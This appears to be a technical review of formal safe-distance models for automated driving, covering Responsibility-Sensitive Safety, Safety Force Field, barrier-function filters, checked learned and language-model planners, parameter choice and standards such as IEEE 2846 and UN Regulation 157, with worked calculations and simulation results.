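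A follower closing at 20 m/s on a slower car 50 m ahead can avoid a crash if the slower car holds its speed. Braking at 8 m/s², the follower matches that speed with 25 m of the gap left. But at 130 km/h, a 1.8-second headway is 65 m, and the follower needs 81 m to stop at the same braking rate, so it would hit a stationary queue 65 m ahead.

The filter commands harder braking than the car can achieve when something changes suddenly, as in a cut-in, or when the sensors detect a slow vehicle late. If the car instead approaches the 8 m/s vehicle from far away, the filter with γ = 0.5 starts to slow it at a gap of 90 m and never commands more than 3.9 m/s² of braking.

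The remedy is to include braking distances in h, as RSS does. Using the stopping condition,

h = d − v_r·t − v_r²/(2b_r) + v_f²/(2b_f)

The rate of change now also depends on the leader's acceleration a_f, which is negative when it brakes:

dh/dt = v_f − v_r − a·(t + v_r/b_r) + v_f·a_f/b_f

Suppose the follower brakes at b_r, so that a = −b_r. The follower's speed then cancels out, leaving

dh/dt = v_f·(1 + a_f/b_f) + b_r·t

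If the leader brakes no harder than b_f, the bracket can't be negative, so h rises. Braking at b_r therefore always satisfies the constraint, and the filter never has to brake harder than b_r from any state where h is zero or above.

With t = 1 second, b_r = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the boundary behind the 8 m/s vehicle moves out from 50.4 m to 89.3 m. At 89.3 m, the limit is −3.5 m/s² if that vehicle holds its speed and −4.9 m/s² if it brakes as hard as it can. The boundary moves out only when the leader is slower. With both cars at 28 m/s, it is 44.3 m, less than the headway rule requires.

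RSS adds an allowance for acceleration during the response time, which matters because a computer updates its commands at intervals. According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), another advantage of the worst-case formula is that the car doesn't have to estimate what other road users intend.

The repair doesn't help if a cut-in has already put the follower inside the boundary. At 50.4 m, the follower is 39 m too close. If the slow vehicle then brakes hard to a stop, the follower will hit it unless the follower steers away.

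### RSS as a filter around a planner

Strauss and Mitsch describe RSS as a control envelope: the planner acts freely until the distance is unsafe, and then RSS imposes the proper response. In software, the envelope is a wrapper around any planner, including one that nobody can verify. In *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, the response starts slightly earlier, when the car is about to violate the safe-distance condition.

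A barrier function reduces the permitted acceleration gradually as the gap closes, while the RSS wrapper does nothing until the gap reaches the threshold and then requires braking at b_r. The wrapper's guarantee is the one already proved for RSS, and it depends on the vehicle ahead braking no harder than b_f. RSS is known to have been used in the test fleet that Koopman and colleagues described in 2019, but this doesn't show that cars on sale use it.

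### Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the chip company NVIDIA's own filter for driving software. It defines a safety procedure, which for a car is to brake firmly to a stop while bringing its sideways movement to zero. A car's claimed set is the stretch of road it could occupy at each future moment if it braked at least as hard as that procedure requires, up to its physical limit. All road users must apply their safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap.

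When one car follows another, the critical moment comes when the follower, braking by its safety procedure, would just touch a leader braking as hard as possible. If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h and the follower brakes at 6 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s², this happens at a gap of 16.1 m. The method compares the cars' positions at every moment, not only after they have stopped, so it also works when the follower has better brakes than the leader. In the earlier example, where stopping distances alone gave 6.25 m, it gives the correct 12.5 m without a separate formula.

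The guarantee depends on the safety potential, a number that measures how much two cars' claimed sets overlap. One version adds up how long each car would keep moving after the first overlap. Only the two cars' actions can change the potential, so its rate of change is the sum of two terms, one for each car. A car's safety procedure never makes that car's term positive. If both cars do at least as well as their safety procedures, the sum can't be positive, so a potential that starts at zero stays at zero.

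The same test determines which car has to brake. Braking by the leader makes the overlap worse, so the leader may drive freely up to the braking limit and the follower has to brake. In a close cut-in, the car moving over has to steer back, while the car it cuts in on has to brake and may swerve away. If cars close in from both sides, the car in the middle has to brake hard and follow its lane. The software can show the result as a map of the allowed combinations of steering and acceleration.

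Safety Force Field and RSS differ in several design choices:

| | RSS | Safety Force Field |
|---|---|---|
| Danger exists when | the distances along and across the road are both too short | claimed sets overlap |
| Response time | part of the formula | a margin each manufacturer adds for its own system |
| Right of way | part of the junction rules | left to a separate layer |
| Evasive manoeuvres | required if they are safe | allowed if they reduce the overlap at least as much as the safety procedure |
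| No collisions if | everyone complies | everyone complies |

In dense traffic, a car edging diagonally into a slow queue has no safe distance either along the road or across it, so RSS treats the situation as dangerous. Nistér and colleagues argue that Safety Force Field allows this move because it considers both directions together. It can also work without lane markings, for example in a car park, by defining "no sideways movement" as driving straight on or keeping the current steering angle.

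Safety Force Field leaves right of way out of its collision check, so the check doesn't depend on traffic lights, signs or local rules, any of which the car might misread. But a car can obey Safety Force Field and still drive badly, for instance by stopping in the middle of a junction and blocking everyone, because standing still is always allowed. A separate part of the software has to make it give way.

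The method also needs accurate measurements. Nistér and colleagues propose using the least favourable value within each measurement's uncertainty range, so an obstacle is treated as larger and closer than measured. For outright errors, such as a missed pedestrian, they propose running the calculation separately on three independent perception systems and permitting the commands allowed by a majority of the three calculations.

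In *Innovation Requires Originality*, Mobileye accused NVIDIA of copying RSS. It wrote that NVIDIA had contacted it in 2018 about working together and then withdrawn, and that reading the Safety Force Field paper felt like "looking in the mirror". NVIDIA dates its own mathematical paper to 2017, the year RSS was published. The two models largely agree on car following. Adding a 0.6-second response time to the example increases the distance from 16.1 m to 32.7 m, equal to the RSS figure without its acceleration term. The models differ mainly in crowded lanes, at junctions and in places without lanes.

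NVIDIA's developer manual, the *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, lists Safety Force Field as a module in NVIDIA DRIVE software releases that corrects any command violating a constraint. It is harder to establish which cars use it. According to NVIDIA, the new Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end AI model for core driving, with a conventional safety system running in parallel. That system is built on Halos, the safety programme NVIDIA announced in March 2025. NVIDIA also says it pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. These descriptions show that NVIDIA still pairs learned driving models with a separate check, but they don't establish that the check is Safety Force Field.

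### Reinforcement learning with a safe-distance rule

A learned planner has no built-in rule for keeping a safe distance, so it is an obvious candidate for a filter. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Yan and colleagues used this method to train a planner for motorway driving in the CARLA simulator. The planner can speed up, hold speed, slow down or change lane.

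At each step, the program checks the distances to four vehicles, those in front and behind in the car's own lane and in the neighbouring lane. The distance rule uses stopping distances and includes the extra term for a follower with better brakes. A fixed table then lists the allowed actions. For example, if only the gap ahead is too short, the car may slow down or change lane. The first neural network picks from all four actions. If the table forbids its choice, a second network picks from the remaining three, and so on, for up to 11 networks in total. The reward also depends on distance and is zero while the car is in an unsafe state.

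Yan and colleagues compared this system with an ordinary learned driver and with one that tries its actions in order of preference until it finds a safe one. They also tested the latter with their own method of adapting the rules to lanes and ramps, which, for example, counts a vehicle near the lane line in both lanes. The table gives the share of runs without a collision. In the last three rows, other cars sometimes forced their way into the lane.

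| Situation | No safety rule | Action check | Action check with adapted rules | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Joining from a ramp | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaving by an exit | 62.1% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 5.0% | 38.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Joining, forced lane changes | 62.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 95.4% |
| Leaving, forced lane changes | 27.5% | 66.6% | 85.8% | 92.7% |

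In ordinary traffic, a simple distance check removes nearly all the collisions, and the 11 networks add almost nothing, but the networks matter more when other cars behave badly. In a separate test on a road with more lanes, the full system had no collisions in normal traffic and averaged 7.3 m/s. With forced lane changes, it crashed in 13.4 percent of runs and averaged 6.7 m/s. The full system reached the off-ramp in only 80.2 percent of normal runs, but the action check reached it in just 42.3 percent.

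The table always leaves the car an action, but it doesn't guarantee that the action is safe. When the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and the neighbouring lane is blocked, the table allows only holding speed. RSS would make the car brake, because it holds the driver behind responsible for the rear gap.

The speeds were also far below those on a motorway. Yan and colleagues capped the car at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and surrounding traffic started at 5 to 6 m/s. The car could see 50 m ahead, but at 30 m/s it would need 75 m to stop with the 6 m/s² of braking they allowed. The program also took every vehicle's exact position from the simulator, so the tests left out sensor errors.

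### Checking a language model's decisions

Lin and colleagues add a stricter check to SanDRA, their language-model planner. The model ranks three combinations of a speed action and a lane action, and the checker rejects any that would leave the car with no position and speed it can safely reach.

In one test, the user had told the model to drive faster as the car approached traffic lights at 7.7 m/s behind another vehicle. The model's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds, when the predicted position of the vehicle ahead covered all of it. The second choice, moving right at the same speed, also failed, but the checker accepted the third, slowing down in the current lane. When Lin and colleagues added German traffic rules to the check, the third choice failed too, because the car could not keep a safe distance without braking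 abruptly. The car then carried out its fallback and stopped.

The checker verifies a new fallback in parallel with the plans, so by induction the car always has a safe course available. The car needs this fallback because language models are slow. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds on average to answer, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 154 m. A small model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds, and the check took 0.03 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations without a language model was faster than waiting for a model to answer.

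Lin and colleagues ran SanDRA 30 times in each of three simulated motorway settings: four lanes, four lanes with denser traffic, and five lanes with the same denser traffic. They compared it with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver that draws on stored experience. SanDRA predicted the motion of other vehicles either by assuming that each would hold its speed or by covering every behaviour within set limits. The figures are in the order of the settings, and the distances count only completed runs.

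| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Time in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | 117, 95, 102 m | not applicable |
| SanDRA, constant speeds | 83%, 73%, 83% | 114, 94, 99 m | 6.5%, 6.8%, 7.3% |
| SanDRA, constant speeds and traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | 84, 68, 73 m | 25.2%, 25.0%, 26.1% |
| SanDRA, all behaviours | 100%, 100%, 100% | 114, 89, 86 m | 3.8%, 7.4%, 7.9% |
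| SanDRA, all behaviours and traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 86, 70, 72 m | 25.9%, 26.9%, 25.8% |

Predicting constant speeds wasn't enough, because the car could have no safe option left by the time another driver braked, and the fallback then came too late. Covering all behaviours prevented every collision but reduced DiLu's distance by 2 to 16 percent. Adding the traffic rules increased the reduction to between 26 and 30 percent. Having no collisions in 30 runs is modest evidence, since it is compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 10 percent, and the runs were ten starting situations repeated three times. The proof is stronger support, but it depends on other drivers staying within the assumed limits.

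### Abrupt braking and repeated interventions

Hasuo notes that proper responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel use. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h with a gap 1 m below the 48.3 m that RSS requires. For every 1 m/s the follower slows down, the required distance falls by 5.7 m. Braking at 6 m/s² therefore restores a safe gap in about 0.03 seconds, far less time than real brakes take to build up force. If the planner is still set to close the gap, the car crosses the threshold again as soon as the planner regains control. Passengers would feel repeated sharp braking, and a driver close behind might not react in time.

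A controller can avoid hard braking at the safe distance by making the limit gradual. With a barrier function based on braking distance, as a car nears the boundary behind a leader travelling at the same speed, its permitted acceleration shrinks to zero, and it settles there without braking hard. A smaller γ makes the transition gentler and leaves a larger gap. The planner can also include the distance in its own objective or constraints, as Yang and colleagues do, so that the filter rarely has to act. Nistér and colleagues take a similar view of Safety Force Field. They accept that relying on its constraint alone would not give a comfortable ride, and want the constraint to be the minimum that guarantees safety, with the rest of the software driving comfortably within it.

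Switching between different kinds of controller can cause a jolt, for example when a rule-based module takes over from a neural network. Yan and colleagues try to avoid this by using networks of the same design for every substitute action. Eberhart and colleagues limit how often control can pass back and forth, which prevents endless switching but doesn't make any single intervention gentler.

Most of SanDRA's simulated scenarios began with the car already too close to the vehicle ahead, so with the traffic rules switched on it spent its first few steps in emergency braking. The fallback rate of about 26 percent therefore overstates how often a car that started at a proper distance would need the fallback. Lin and colleagues suggest relaxing the rules, or adjusting a plan that breaks one instead of stopping the car. Covering all behaviours without the traffic rules avoided collisions but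 led to needless braking. The car complied with the rule against abrupt braking for only 14 to 16 of the 30 steps, compared with 15 to 24 for DiLu. Lin and colleagues also define any braking by the fallback as justified, so compliance with that rule doesn't show whether the fallback brakes too often.

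## How should reaction times and braking rates be chosen?

Reasonable-looking reaction times and braking rates can produce very different distances, and a controller holds whatever distance the formula produces. *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for Intel's software library for calculating RSS distances, describes the values as open for discussion or regulation and offers its own only as a starting point. The running example uses values that Reimann and colleagues matched to the German "half the speedometer" rule, so its close agreement with that rule at 100 km/h is not evidence that RSS is right.

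### What each value costs

In the table, two cars travel at 100 km/h, and each row changes one value in the example. The last column converts the distance to lane capacity. Each car occupies the gap plus its own length of 4.5 m, so with a 48.3 m gap about 1,900 cars pass in an hour (100,000/52.8).

| Change to the example | RSS distance | Headway | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.6 s, 5, 6 and 8 m/s²) | 48.3 m | 1.7 s | 1,900 |
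| Response time of 1 s | 71.6 m | 2.6 s | 1,310 |
| Follower brakes at 4 m/s² | 87.7 m | 3.2 s | 1,080 |
| Leader brakes at 12 m/s² | 64.4 m | 2.3 s | 1,450 |
| No acceleration during the response | 32.7 m | 1.2 s | 2,690 |

Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 5.6 m to the safe distance, twice what the car covers in that time, because the follower is assumed to accelerate while responding. The follower's braking rate has the largest effect in this table. Lowering it from 6 to 4 m/s² cuts lane capacity by more than 40 percent.

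A low braking rate for the follower also makes lane capacity fall more as speed rises. With the example values, a lane carries about 1,960 cars an hour at 50 km/h and 1,780 at 130 km/h. If the follower brakes at 4 m/s², the figures are about 1,340 and 950. These are upper limits for a lane full of identical cars, each exactly at its minimum distance.

Intel suggests a response time of 1 second for the automated car, acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. The two braking rates come from German driving schools. At 100 km/h, these values require a distance of 104 m, about twice the 50 m given by the "half the speedometer" rule, and allow about 930 cars an hour. Intel warns that a wide difference between the two braking rates makes dense traffic impossible. But 8 m/s² isn't the worst case, since modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s².

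As one remedy, Intel considers assuming that no car accelerates past the speed limit. A car already travelling at a limit of 100 km/h would then need a safe distance of 76 m instead of 104 m. Intel decided against a shorter distance for a car that only has no plan to accelerate, because the car might speed up unintentionally, for example downhill, and because the distance would apply regardless of the car's plan if regulators made the formula law.

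The values for sideways acceleration and braking come from lane width. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3 m lane is half a metre from the line. Intel assumes that other drivers take 2 seconds to respond, and a car accelerating sideways at 0.2 m/s² for 2 seconds drifts 0.4 m. Braking sideways at 0.8 m/s² stops the drift within another 0.1 m. Any higher acceleration would exceed the half metre, and two cars driving normally in neighbouring lanes would count as in conflict.

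### Fixed values on a changing road

Koopman and colleagues object that no single set of values suits every road. The follower may brake worse than its specification because its brakes are hot or wet, or its tyres are cold or worn. The leader may brake better than expected because its owner has fitted better tyres. On a 10 percent downhill grade, each car loses about 1 m/s² of braking, which raises the example distance from 48 to 57 m. Two cars on the same road can also have different grip. The leader might brake on a strip that traffic has cleared of snow while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

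Koopman and colleagues calculate distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), where the follower takes half a second to respond and accelerates at 0.3 g during that time. On a good road, the follower then brakes at 0.6 g or more and the leader at up to 1 g.

1. During the response time, the follower covers 12.9 m and reaches 26.5 m/s.
2. At 0.6 g, it then needs 59.5 m to stop.
3. The leader stops in 31.9 m.
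4. The follower needs a gap of 12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 m.

If the follower is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, the second step becomes 714 m, and the required gap is 695 m. Most of that gap comes from the difference between the two cars' braking rates. If both could brake at exactly 0.05 g, a gap of 90 m would be enough.

If a manufacturer fixed the good-road value, its cars would keep a gap of only 40.5 m on ice. If the car ahead stopped on a clear patch, the car behind would hit it at about 25 m/s, having lost almost no speed. If the manufacturer fixed the ice value instead, its cars would keep a gap of 695 m in summer, and a lane of them would carry about 130 vehicles an hour instead of 2,000.

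Koopman and colleagues propose splitting the conditions in which the car may drive into small regions, called micro-operational design domains, each with its own limits and its own proven distance. They reject feeding probability distributions into the formula because that would give up much of the benefit of a proof, and they reject choosing a "worst" value that is only usually the worst because that hides the uncertainty. This extract from their example uses the same speeds and response time.

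| Leader's hardest braking | Follower's braking 0.05–0.1 g | Follower's braking 0.3–0.4 g | Follower's braking 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 m | 68.2 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
| Over 1 g | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

Each cell uses the worst combination within its ranges. The bottom row has no upper limit, so the calculation treats the leader as able to stop instantly.

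A new region is worth adding only if it shortens the distance in a common situation and the car can tell that it is in that region. The car might have to test its brakes occasionally to find out. It should also switch regions before conditions change, for example by slowing down ahead of a bridge when the temperature is near freezing. The proof covers driving within a region, so the uncertainty is now about whether the car has picked the right region.

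### What IEEE 2846 settles

For each of a set of traffic situations, the standard IEEE 2846-2022, from the engineering body IEEE, lists which kinds of behaviour by other road users a safety model must put a limit on. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied it to four situations:

- **Following another road user.** The model needs a limit on how hard the one in front may brake.
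- **Driving with someone behind as well.** It also needs the highest acceleration of the one behind and the least braking to expect from it.
- **Driving alongside.** The limits cover sideways speed, acceleration and braking, the direction in which the other is heading, and how far it wanders within its lane.
- **A pedestrian or cyclist crossing without a crosswalk.** The limits cover forward and sideways movement and how quickly the person changes direction.

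In the car-following formula, the first requirement covers only b_f, and the standard sets no number for it. One developer could assume 7 m/s² and another 12 m/s², and with the other example values their cars would keep 41 m and 64 m at 100 km/h. The standard leaves the response time, the acceleration and b_r to the developer because they describe the automated car itself. Of these, b_r is the braking rate that reduced capacity the most in the first table. Li and colleagues point out that the standard also has no procedure for assessing conformity. It leaves errors in perception and prediction out of its scope.

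IEEE (2022) lists the 2022 edition as active, with an amendment numbered 2846a-2025. According to IEEE's *February 2024 Status Report* (2024), the amendment adds situations and types of road user. IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, lists the amendment as complete but pending publication. The group has also published IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice for deciding which assumptions apply as a situation unfolds and finding values for them. Using either document does not guarantee that a car is safe.

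### Values from recorded traffic

Certad and colleagues estimated the missing values from drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings last almost three hours and contain 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program found every case of the four situations and took the most extreme value of each quantity as its limit. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the vehicle in front braked at up to 2.01 m/s². Cyclists in front braked at up to 2.46 m/s².

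Setting b_f to 2.01 m/s² would make a car dangerous. With the other example values at 50 km/h, the RSS formula gives a distance of zero. The correction for a follower with better brakes raises this to only 3.5 m, but the follower would need 20.9 m if the leader braked at 8 m/s². Nobody in the recordings had to make an emergency stop, so the highest value shows how hard people brake on a quiet campus rather than how hard they can brake, and more data can only raise it.

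The opposite error affects limits on the minimum a driver will do. The smallest sideways braking recorded for vehicles alongside was 0.0001 m/s², presumably because the driver had no reason to brake sideways at that moment. A car that accelerated sideways at the recorded maximum of 1.18 m/s² for 0.6 seconds and then braked at 0.0001 m/s² would drift 2.5 km sideways. A useful limit has to come from moments when a driver was correcting a dangerous drift. The recordings also contained no response times, which Certad and colleagues left to the existing literature.

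A longer recording would help, but the developer would still have to decide how rare an event the car may ignore.

Königshof, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways*, studied overtaking, where the parameters matter even more than in steady following. A car at 130 km/h approaching a lorry at 80 km/h needs a gap of 119 m with the example values, or 183 m if the car brakes at only 4 m/s². To overtake without slowing down, it has to start changing lanes before it gets that close.

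Other researchers have calibrated the parameters to ordinary human driving. Yang and colleagues summarize three such studies and write that values matching the average driver may be too risky in bad conditions and inefficient in good ones.

### Drivers who keep less than the RSS distance

Reimann and colleagues found in their German motorway recordings that many people drive closer than RSS allows. An automated car that keeps 48 m in such traffic leaves room for others to pull in. Suppose a car moving at the same speed pulls into the middle of the gap, leaving about 22 m in front of the automated car. Under RSS, the automated car must brake at 6 m/s² until the gap is safe again, even though nothing ahead has slowed down. The braking lasts just over three quarters of a second, slows the car to about 83 km/h and widens the gap to nearly 24 m. The driver behind may be less than a second away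 and has no obvious reason to expect the sharp braking.

One answer is that an automated vehicle can safely follow as closely as people do because it reacts faster. Althoff and Lösch examined this idea in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, using recordings of thousands of vehicles in the United States. They treated each vehicle as an automated one that drove exactly as the human had but reacted much faster.

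Faster reactions shorten the required distance only up to a point. With the other example values unchanged, a car that responded instantly would still need 16 m at 100 km/h, because RSS assumes that it brakes less hard than the car in front. To follow at 25 m, the distance at which German fines begin, a car would have to respond in 0.17 seconds. A manufacturer that wants human-like gaps therefore also has to assume that its car brakes nearly as hard as the one ahead.

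*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), by the Mobileye researchers who created RSS, argues that safety need not reduce traffic flow. It proposes a driver-assistance system for ordinary cars that brakes gently as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. Existing emergency braking activates only when the time to collision is two seconds or less, so a car can drive a few centimetres behind another at nearly the same speed without triggering it. Gentle braking would also be less likely to surprise the driver behind. The system would slow only drivers who follow too closely, whereas lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h makes every journey take 66 percent longer.

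Gentle braking needs a longer distance, however. In their version of the formula, the follower's deceleration builds up gradually. If braking starts at once and the deceleration grows by 2 m/s² every second up to 6 m/s², a car at 100 km/h needs a gap of 55 m, or a headway of two seconds, compared with 16 m for full braking from the start. Many cars in the German recordings were closer than two seconds, so with these values the system would often brake in ordinary traffic.

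Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not simulate or measure traffic flow. Their argument works if most drivers already keep a safe distance, but the German recordings suggest that many don't on a busy motorway. A system that built up braking faster would intervene less often, but would lose some of the gentleness that is supposed to make it acceptable.

Weast treats the choice as a social one and expects each region to adjust the RSS values to local expectations. That would settle who decides how to balance safety against traffic flow, but a regional value would still be wrong at times, because the same road can be dry in the morning and icy at night.

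### Adjusting the values while driving

VLM-CASE, the 2026 controller by Yang and colleagues, sets its values from front-camera images. A vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, labels each image by road surface, weather, day or night, and lighting. It picks from fixed labels because such models are better at recognising categories than at estimating numbers. A table then converts the road surface to a friction value of 0.8 (dry), 0.4 (wet) or 0.2 (snow), which allows braking at 7.8, 3.9 or 2.0 m/s². The controller uses that rate as b_r in the RSS formula, unless the brakes are too weak to reach it.

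The other three labels give a visibility score between 0 and 1. The controller adds a margin to the RSS distance. This margin grows with speed and disappears when visibility is perfect. In simulation, the average gap behind a car at constant speed was 24 m on a clear day and 48 m on an unlit night.

Yang and colleagues compared the system with an identical controller that always assumed a dry road and good visibility. In the hardest test, the car ahead braked to a stop on a dry road, a wet road on a rainy night, or a snow-covered road. They ran each system 18 times in each condition.

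| System | Dry | Wet, rainy night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dry-road values | 100% | 94% | 50% |
| Adjusts visibility only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Adjusts friction only | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Adjusts both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the failures on snow, the car slid out of its lane because it braked and steered harder than the snow allowed, even though the gap was long enough to avoid a rear-end collision. The friction value therefore matters for steering as well as stopping distance.

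*SafeCast* (2025), a model that predicts how nearby vehicles will move, aims to avoid excessive caution by inferring their RSS acceleration and braking limits from their recent movements instead of using fixed values. A controller that set its following distance this way would have the same problem as the campus data, since a driver who has braked gently for the last few seconds may still brake hard in an emergency.

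The response time can also change during a journey. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, consider a car that sends part of its computing to a nearby server over a mobile network. This saves energy and computing power on board, but the car has to wait longer for results. They measured the delay by making an obstacle appear in front of a simulated car 500 times. In 99 percent of cases, the car reacted within 0.319 seconds when it planned its route on board and within 0.450 seconds when the server planned it. With the other example values, the RSS distances at 100 km/h are 32.8 m and 39.9 m.

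Dehler and colleagues use the difference to define three states:

- **Safe.** The gap is long enough for the slower, remote planner, so the car may use it.
- **Guarded.** The gap is too short for the remote planner but still long enough for the car to switch to its own planner and respond, which takes 0.373 seconds in total. In the example, this is a gap between 35.7 and 39.9 m. The car keeps using the server but starts its own planner at a low rate.
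- **Dangerous.** The gap is too short even for that. The car switches to its own planner and makes the proper response.

Starting the on-board planner early cut the switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds. In eight test drives in the German city of Ulm, the guarded state avoided an unnecessary switch seven times and six times gave the car time to prepare for a necessary one. Four times the car went directly from safe to dangerous, with no time to prepare. The test drives used longer response times, including an extra 0.3 seconds to make critical situations easier to create.

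### When the estimate is wrong

If a car's braking rate is overestimated, the mathematics of RSS still holds, but its safety guarantee no longer covers that car. In the running example, the follower is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² and keeps a gap of 48.3 m. If the road under the follower is slippery and it brakes at only 4 m/s² while the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it can hit the stationary leader at about 64 km/h. The error would not show until the follower braked. Underestimating the follower's braking rate causes no crash but makes the gap longer than necessary.

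A correct braking estimate can also come too late, because the RSS proof assumes that the gap was safe a moment earlier under the same values. If a car keeping the minimum gap detects only at the edge of a wet patch that its braking has dropped from 6 to 4 m/s², the distance it needs grows from 48 to 88 m, and it is 40 m too close although nobody has driven badly. It has to detect the change early enough to drop back, or to slow to about 81 km/h, while the grip is still good. A forward-facing camera can give that warning, but a sensor that measures grip under the wheels can't.

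After training on 8,448 labelled images from a simulator, VLM-CASE got the road surface wrong in only six of 1,056 test images. The test images came from the same simulator, which makes the task easier than on real roads. VLM-CASE makes a new judgement every two seconds, so at that error rate it would make a mistake about every six minutes. Some mistakes would be harmless, such as taking a dry road for a wet one. Others could last, because consecutive images of the same stretch of road look alike. Half of the snow runs with fixed dry-road values failed, which shows how serious a lasting mistake on snow could be.

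The labels are also slightly old. The model takes 1.2 seconds to label an image, so just before the next labels arrive, the controller is using an image taken about 3.2 seconds earlier. A car at 90 km/h travels 80 m in that time.

Dehler and colleagues acknowledge that their software regularly exceeds the 99 percent limit. It runs about ten times a second, so on average this happens once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next calculation follows a tenth of a second later and will very likely be on time. But with the example values, a car using the server at 100 km/h needs another 5.6 m if it responds a tenth of a second late. In the worst case, it hits the stopped car in front at about 29 km/h.

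Dehler and colleagues note that dense traffic can slow the software and is also where drivers brake suddenly. The chance of a late response in an emergency is therefore higher than the one in a hundred expected if delays were random. A stricter limit, or one measured in dense traffic, would bring the guarantee closer to what the proof requires, but it would also lengthen the gap and reduce the time during which the car could use the server.

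## How do the models judge the same traffic?

Even with correct braking values, the models would give different results for the same traffic, because they assess different things. The table compares a headway rule, RSS, a reference driver model such as the two in UN Regulation 157, and ISO 34502.

| | Headway rule | RSS | Reference driver model | ISO 34502 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it asserts | The gap is at least a set number of seconds long | No collision follows if everyone keeps to the limits, and whoever breaks them is responsible | A particular collision was or was not preventable | A system meets its safety objective across a defined range of situations |
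| Whom it binds | The driver or system behind | Every road user in theory, and in practice the automated car that adopts it | The manufacturer, whose system must do at least as well | The developer who claims conformity |
| Stage of use | Driving and testing | Design, driving and testing | Testing | Design and testing |
| What it assumes of others | Nothing | They accelerate, brake and swerve within set limits | They follow the path and speeds fixed in the scenario | They behave within the range that the developer judged foreseeable |
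| Output | A time in seconds | A distance in metres and a required response | "Preventable" or "not preventable" | A set of test scenarios and a judgement of the system |

### One cut-in

Suppose the subject vehicle is doing 100 km/h on a motorway when another car moves into its lane at 64 km/h, 10 m/s slower. The table shows the threshold gap under each standard, using the RSS values that gave 48 m for two cars at equal speed.

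| Standard | Gap | Meaning of a shorter gap |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 77 m | The situation is dangerous |
| Two-second rule | 56 m | The headway is too short |
| German threshold for fines | 25 m | A driver who stays there faces a fine |
| Japanese reference driver | 14 m | Even this driver crashes |
| UN Regulation 157 cut-in criterion | 12 m | The criterion no longer requires the system to avoid a crash |

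The last two gaps apply when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, and the Japanese figure assumes that the car moves sideways at 1 m/s. ISO 34502 has no row because its public text sets no distance. The Japanese manufacturers' procedure would put the boundary for this cut-in at a starting gap of about 25 m.

RSS and the UN criterion are 65 m apart, and both can be right:

1. If the other car holds its speed, the subject vehicle only has to lose 10 m/s. With the regulation's delay of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², that uses up 3.5 + 8.3 = 11.8 m.
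2. If the other car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² as soon as it has moved over, the same subject vehicle needs 54 m.
3. The remaining 22 m come from the longer response time in the RSS example, 0.6 seconds, and its allowance for a car that is still accelerating.

With a gap of 40 m, the subject vehicle can slow down and follow a car moving at a steady speed by braking at only 1.4 m/s². But if that car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the subject vehicle, braking at 6 m/s², hits it at about 47 km/h. Singh and colleagues note this difference in their classification of safety metrics: RSS assumes the worst case for the other vehicle, while the UN criterion assumes a steady speed.

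### Four simulated drivers on recorded traffic

Any of these rules can also control a simulated car, so crashes can be counted. De Gelder and Op den Camp did this in their replays of German motorway recordings. One driver followed the UN cut-in criterion, one was the Japanese driver, one braked as soon as both RSS distances were too short, and one was the fuzzy driver. The table gives the share of simulations that ended in a collision.

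| Driver | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Cut-out (8,190 runs) | Leader brakes (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN cut-in criterion | 9.6% | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| Japanese driver | 14.9% | 0.8% | 27.0% |
| RSS | 7.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Fuzzy driver | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The recordings contained no crashes and the researchers shortened the gaps to provoke some, so these figures are not crash rates for real traffic. RSS had the fewest collisions in every column. Part of its advantage behind a braking leader comes from the set-up, because at the shorter starting headways the RSS driver is already closer than its safe distance and starts to brake before the leader does. The UN cut-in criterion does badly behind a braking leader because it does not account for the leader's braking, but it was not designed for that situation.

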